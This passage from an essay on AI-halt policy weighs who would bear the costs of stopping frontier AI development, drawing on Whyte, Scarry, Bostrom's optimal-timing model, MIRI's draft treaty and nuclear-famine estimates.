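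MIRI's draft does part of what Scarry recommends, because governments would not have to invent the rules in a panic. But in Saskatchewan, the communities that might need help are themselves parties to the contract, whereas MIRI's draft leaves the rules to two governments.

Scarry would probably object most strongly to Yudkowsky's call for nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war. She compares nuclear weapons to torture because both injure people who can't defend themselves, and governments use both in the name of populations that haven't authorized them. Governments that ran this risk to enforce a halt would endanger their own citizens as well as the people they threatened.

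Supporters of a halt mostly cite bombing raids, arms treaties and inspections, but they could also draw lessons from Scarry's examples. They can fairly reply that a village contract has never stopped a government from building a weapon. Floods are also easier to prepare for, because villagers know what one is like, and nobody has ever practiced for a superintelligence. Still, people could practice parts of the response. Hospitals and banks could rehearse working without the data centers that a government might have to shut down, and find out who would be left without care or money.

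Consent is also useful in practice. Under US emergency plans, certain officials would carry special badges so that other drivers would let them through a traffic jam. Scarry points out that nobody has told those drivers about the plan. The president's escape could depend on people whom the government never consulted.

A halt would depend on such people as well. An electrician might notice a warehouse using far too much power, or a customs officer might find chips in a shipment of refrigerators. MIRI's draft relies on whistleblowers and promises them asylum. But the electrician may not report the warehouse if the halt looks like a deal between Washington and Beijing that has nothing to do with the people who live nearby.

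## Where they differ: who is asked to pay

The people who lost out in Whyte's cases had little power and gained little or nothing in return. The guano merchants, the builders of the dam at Celilo Falls and the planners of the Mount Elgon plantation went ahead without their agreement. Whyte also mentions the Site C dam in British Columbia, which violated Indigenous peoples' rights and treaties. Some First Nations in the province were building their own renewable energy projects, which the dam's electricity will crowd out of the market. People can therefore lose a future they had begun to build, as well as something they already have.

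A halt to AI would also take away futures, but the ones worth the most money belong to some of the richest companies in history, so supporters of a halt can fairly say that this is unlike Celilo Falls. But other people would lose something too, and some of them seem much more like the people in Whyte's cases.

### Companies, investors and leading states

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce for nine big cloud companies, five American and four Chinese. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026), Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon alone plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026.

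Some of this spending would still be useful after a halt, because it pays for ordinary cloud computing and because MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, which also needs data centers. But if only a third of the 2027 spending depended on better models, a halt would undermine about $500 billion of that year's investment.

The companies and their investors helped create the danger, and they have lobbyists to object for them. The United States and China would lose the chance to dominate others through AI, but neither would have to join. If the danger is real, the measures would also help keep all of them alive. On each of these points they are better off than the guano laborers were.

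However, a halt that burdened only the leading AI developers would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt that lasts for decades therefore has to restrain people who are not yet competing to build advanced AI.

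### Researchers and countries that are behind

Scher and colleagues think thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to ban. Most of those at the leading companies earn a lot and could find other work. They would lose some of their freedom, but they took part in the race.

By contrast, a doctoral student in Dhaka might find a cheaper way to train a Bengali language model. If her method also made general AI much cheaper to train, she might not be allowed to publish it, even though she had never worked for a company that endangered anyone.

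Her country would face a similar problem. In 2025, University of Oxford researchers found AI data centers in only 32 countries. Under MIRI's limits, American companies would keep the large models they had already trained. Training even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computation the limits would normally allow a newcomer. A country that started late could use the leaders' models but might not be able to build an equal one, much as Site C will leave First Nations buying power in a market they had hoped to supply.

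People from poorer countries have argued for both access to AI and restraint. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. That September, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced in a speech at the United Nations a call for governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Red lines are narrower than a halt, and a government could consistently want both today's AI for its clinics and a ban on systems that might kill its citizens.

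Some poorer countries might even benefit from a halt. About 1.8 million Filipinos work in call centers and similar businesses, and many of them could lose their jobs to better AI. A halt would also keep the leading countries from getting further ahead. Whether that made up for the lost opportunities would depend on how freely the leaders shared the AI they already had.

### Patients who cannot wait

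The sick are the hardest group for supporters of a halt to answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case on their behalf in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse aging.

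Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it. Superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of immediately killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

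The 97 percent risk threshold depends mostly on the assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years. If it gave them 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. Bostrom also told critics that the 97 percent threshold shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

He uses his later models to work out how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table shows the best delay if their work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

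| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Every year of life counts equally | Later years count less (3% a year) | Later years count less, life after launch is twice as good, and people dislike gambling with their lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years |
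| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 14.1 years |

People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism can find support in the bottom row, where the best delay is around 15 years. If safety research removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in the simplest model would be about 31 years. (The paper gives 14.3, but a reader who rebuilt the model found this was a mistake.) So Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they start from different estimates of the danger. But if safety research achieved nothing, launching immediately would be best in the simplest model even at 95 percent risk, because waiting would only mean more deaths before the launch.

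In the simplest model, if research cuts the risk of killing everyone by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but in the model, ordinary deaths during that year would cancel out the gain.

But the model greatly overstates how many people will die of ordinary causes in the near future. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives every person the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, or only roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are young enough to live through a delay. With realistic death rates, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to between eight and ten years.

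An average also doesn't show how people's interests conflict. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the simplest model, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner.

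A poor woman with kidney failure has no influence over AI companies and did nothing to create the danger. But if a superintelligence would have cured her, she could die because of a halt, and nobody is likely to ask for her consent first. Her case challenges the claim that a halt mainly burdens the powerful.

### Would the poor get the cures?

Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume that everyone would live longer. One commenter in the paper's online discussion imagines that only about 3,000 billionaires would. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and launching superintelligence would be worth the risk only if the chance of killing everyone were below about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom deliberately does not address who would benefit, but his argument about the poor depends on the answer.

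The history of HIV treatment suggests what might happen. Doctors had effective drug combinations by 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. Campaigners and makers of cheap generic drugs later brought treatment to many millions. Poor people may therefore get a new medicine eventually, but a delay of several years is fatal to the people who, in Bostrom's argument, cannot wait.

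Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story of seven or eight "fires", or eras, in which people must judge whether newcomers show the face of kinship or the face of death. The story warns of a time of tempting promises that bring suffering to those who accept them. Whyte uses it to discuss settlers in North America, not AI. Someone who hopes that AI will cure the poor may be completely sincere, but that hope doesn't oblige any company to treat them.

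In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the more basic complaint that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people would take the gamble either.

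Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but the omission has a large effect. A commenter changed the simplest model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, as many grandparents probably would. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years.

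Patients may have hopes besides superintelligence. MIRI's draft would allow AI for drug discovery, and Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Money could also help, since one percent of the $957 billion that the nine cloud companies are investing this year is more than twice what the world spent on fighting malaria in 2023. That money belongs to the companies, so a halt alone would not move it to patients, but a government that wanted to make a halt fairer to the sick could tax the companies and spend the revenue on treatment.

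Bostrom does not endorse a particular policy, but he suggests moving quickly towards powerful AI and then perhaps pausing briefly before putting it to full use. He sees advantages in the leading company pausing alone and using its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement, ends when a competitor catches up, and puts the burden of caution on the richest. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, and by his own table, a starting risk of 50 percent would justify years of delay.

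### When governments use force

Bombs would kill nobody if every country obeyed a halt, but if one refused and others attacked its data center, the workers there and people living nearby would be the first to die. The United States and China would be much more likely to bomb a weaker country than each other, since either could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Johor, in southern Malaysia, has become one of Southeast Asia's largest centers for data processing, and more than a million people live in and around its capital, Johor Bahru. Suppose Malaysia stayed outside a halt and a foreign company trained a forbidden model there. A neighbor of the site might own no shares in the company, have no vote on the coalition's council and be unable to sway the Malaysian government. She would resemble the fishing peoples at Celilo Falls more closely than anyone else in AI politics. The difference is that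 if a strike on the site prevented extinction and she survived the attack, it would have saved her life too.

A nuclear exchange would spread the harm much further. In a 2022 Nature Food study, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. The explosions kill about 27 million people, and about 250 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people die directly and more than five billion die from famine.

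The United States and Russia have fewer than 500 million people combined, so at least nine in ten of the deaths would be in other countries. Crops would fail most severely in the cooler north, which includes several of the main grain exporters. If those exporters kept their harvests, countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imported food would run short even where their own crops did fairly well.

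These estimates are uncertain. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, and scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling than earlier studies had. North Korea, the country in Yudkowsky's recent example, has about half as many bombs as the smallest scenario uses. Still, when a government accepts "some risk of nuclear exchange", most of the people it puts at risk live under other governments.

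### The same number of deaths, spread two ways

An expected death toll leaves out who would die. In an example with invented numbers, the world has one million people. Of these, 900,000 live in countries that build AI, and 100,000 live in a region that hosts a data center but has no say over it. If nobody acts, AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Either of two policies would eliminate that danger, but each would bring a smaller danger of its own.

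| | People | Risk of death if nobody acts | Risk under policy A | Risk under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries building AI | 900,000 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Region with the data center | 100,000 | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Expected deaths in total | | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Someone who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer either policy. But under policy B, the builders' risk falls by ten percentage points, while the risk to people in the region falls by one. The builders created the danger, yet other people bear almost all the harm of removing it.

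Now suppose that AI had an 8 percent chance of killing everyone instead of 10. Policy B would still look like an enormous success, because it would reduce expected deaths from 80,000 to 9,000. But it would raise the region's risk from 8 percent to 9. The reply that everyone would have died anyway does not help, because the people there would be safer if nobody did anything. Policy A would make everyone safer in both cases.

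Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off, as Bostrom considers doing, would also prefer policy A. Whyte's critique goes further because it also depends on how people came to bear the risk. If the 100,000 people had built the dangerous AI themselves and voted to accept policy B, every number in the table would stay the same, but Whyte would have much less to object to.

Real halts would be messier than either policy. If the builders obeyed a halt, they would bear most of the financial losses, as in policy A, but patients around the world might die waiting for better medicine. An airstrike on a weak country would be much more like policy B.

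### Who pays if nobody stops

Continuing to build AI does harm too, and people are already suffering from it. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) argues that data centers add to greenhouse gas emissions, water use, electronic waste and demand for minerals, and that mining displaces people from their land. Bird, a linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, cites other work for these claims and gives no quantities, so his essay does not show how much of the harm comes from AI.

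Data centers still appear to use a modest share of the world's electricity, about 1.5 percent in 2024 by the International Energy Agency's estimate, though the agency projected that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. The burden on particular places can be much heavier. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power a data center near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had polluted air. In Santiago, Chile, residents worried about drought fought a Google data center that would have used large amounts of water for cooling, and in 2024 Google agreed to start again with an air-cooled design. Neighbors of data centers do sometimes win, then, and some tribal nations in the United States are trying to do the same.

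It is harder to say how much mining AI causes. A 2022 study led by John Owen found that 54 percent of more than 5,000 mining projects for minerals used in clean energy were on or near Indigenous peoples' land. Data centers need some of the same minerals, such as copper, but power grids and electric cars need far more, so AI is adding to a problem that would exist without it.

AI companies also rely on people who do unpleasant work for little money. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid such material. Unlike the people whom rangers forced out of Mount Elgon, these workers agreed to the work, but they had few alternatives and no share in the company's value.

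So the AI race already resembles Whyte's cases in some ways, even if superintelligence never threatens anyone. If it does, people in Boxtown and Nairobi will face the same risk of extinction as the companies' shareholders, but will be much less likely to have grown rich from AI beforehand.

A halt would relieve the neighbors of data centers of only some of these burdens. Under MIRI's draft, existing data centers could keep running, with the same turbines and demand for water. Companies might even build more data centers if demand for today's AI grew. The neighbors would gain more from Sanders's moratorium on construction.

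### Would the powerful pass their losses on?

Even if a halt takes money from AI companies first, other people may end up poorer. A company that cancels a data center lays off builders and stops paying suppliers. A nurse's pension fund may own its shares, and a government may rescue its bank. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put capital into banks that had made bad loans, while nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. The banks later repaid most of that money, but this did not restore the workers' lost years of income.

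Ordinary savers would directly bear only a limited part of the loss, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. But a crash could also hurt people who own no shares, including migrant construction workers in Malaysia and factory workers in Taiwan. If AI spending is propping up the economy, a sudden halt could put them out of work before executives faced comparable hardship.

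This objection makes a halt look less fair, but a halt still differs from the dam at Celilo Falls. Governments can replace much of a lost wage, protect pensions and refuse to bail out shareholders, but they cannot give a people back a flooded fishery. AI companies that continue the race can also burden other people with higher electricity bills and polluted air, so the objection is not a reason to carry on.

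Those who design a halt can decide in advance whom to protect. So far, MIRI's draft raises the idea of compensation only for the owners of AI chips, not for people injured in a mistaken attack. A company that gives up its chips therefore has a better prospect of payment than the family of a cleaner killed when a missile hits the wrong building. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, full compensation for a million chips would cost taxpayers about $31 billion.
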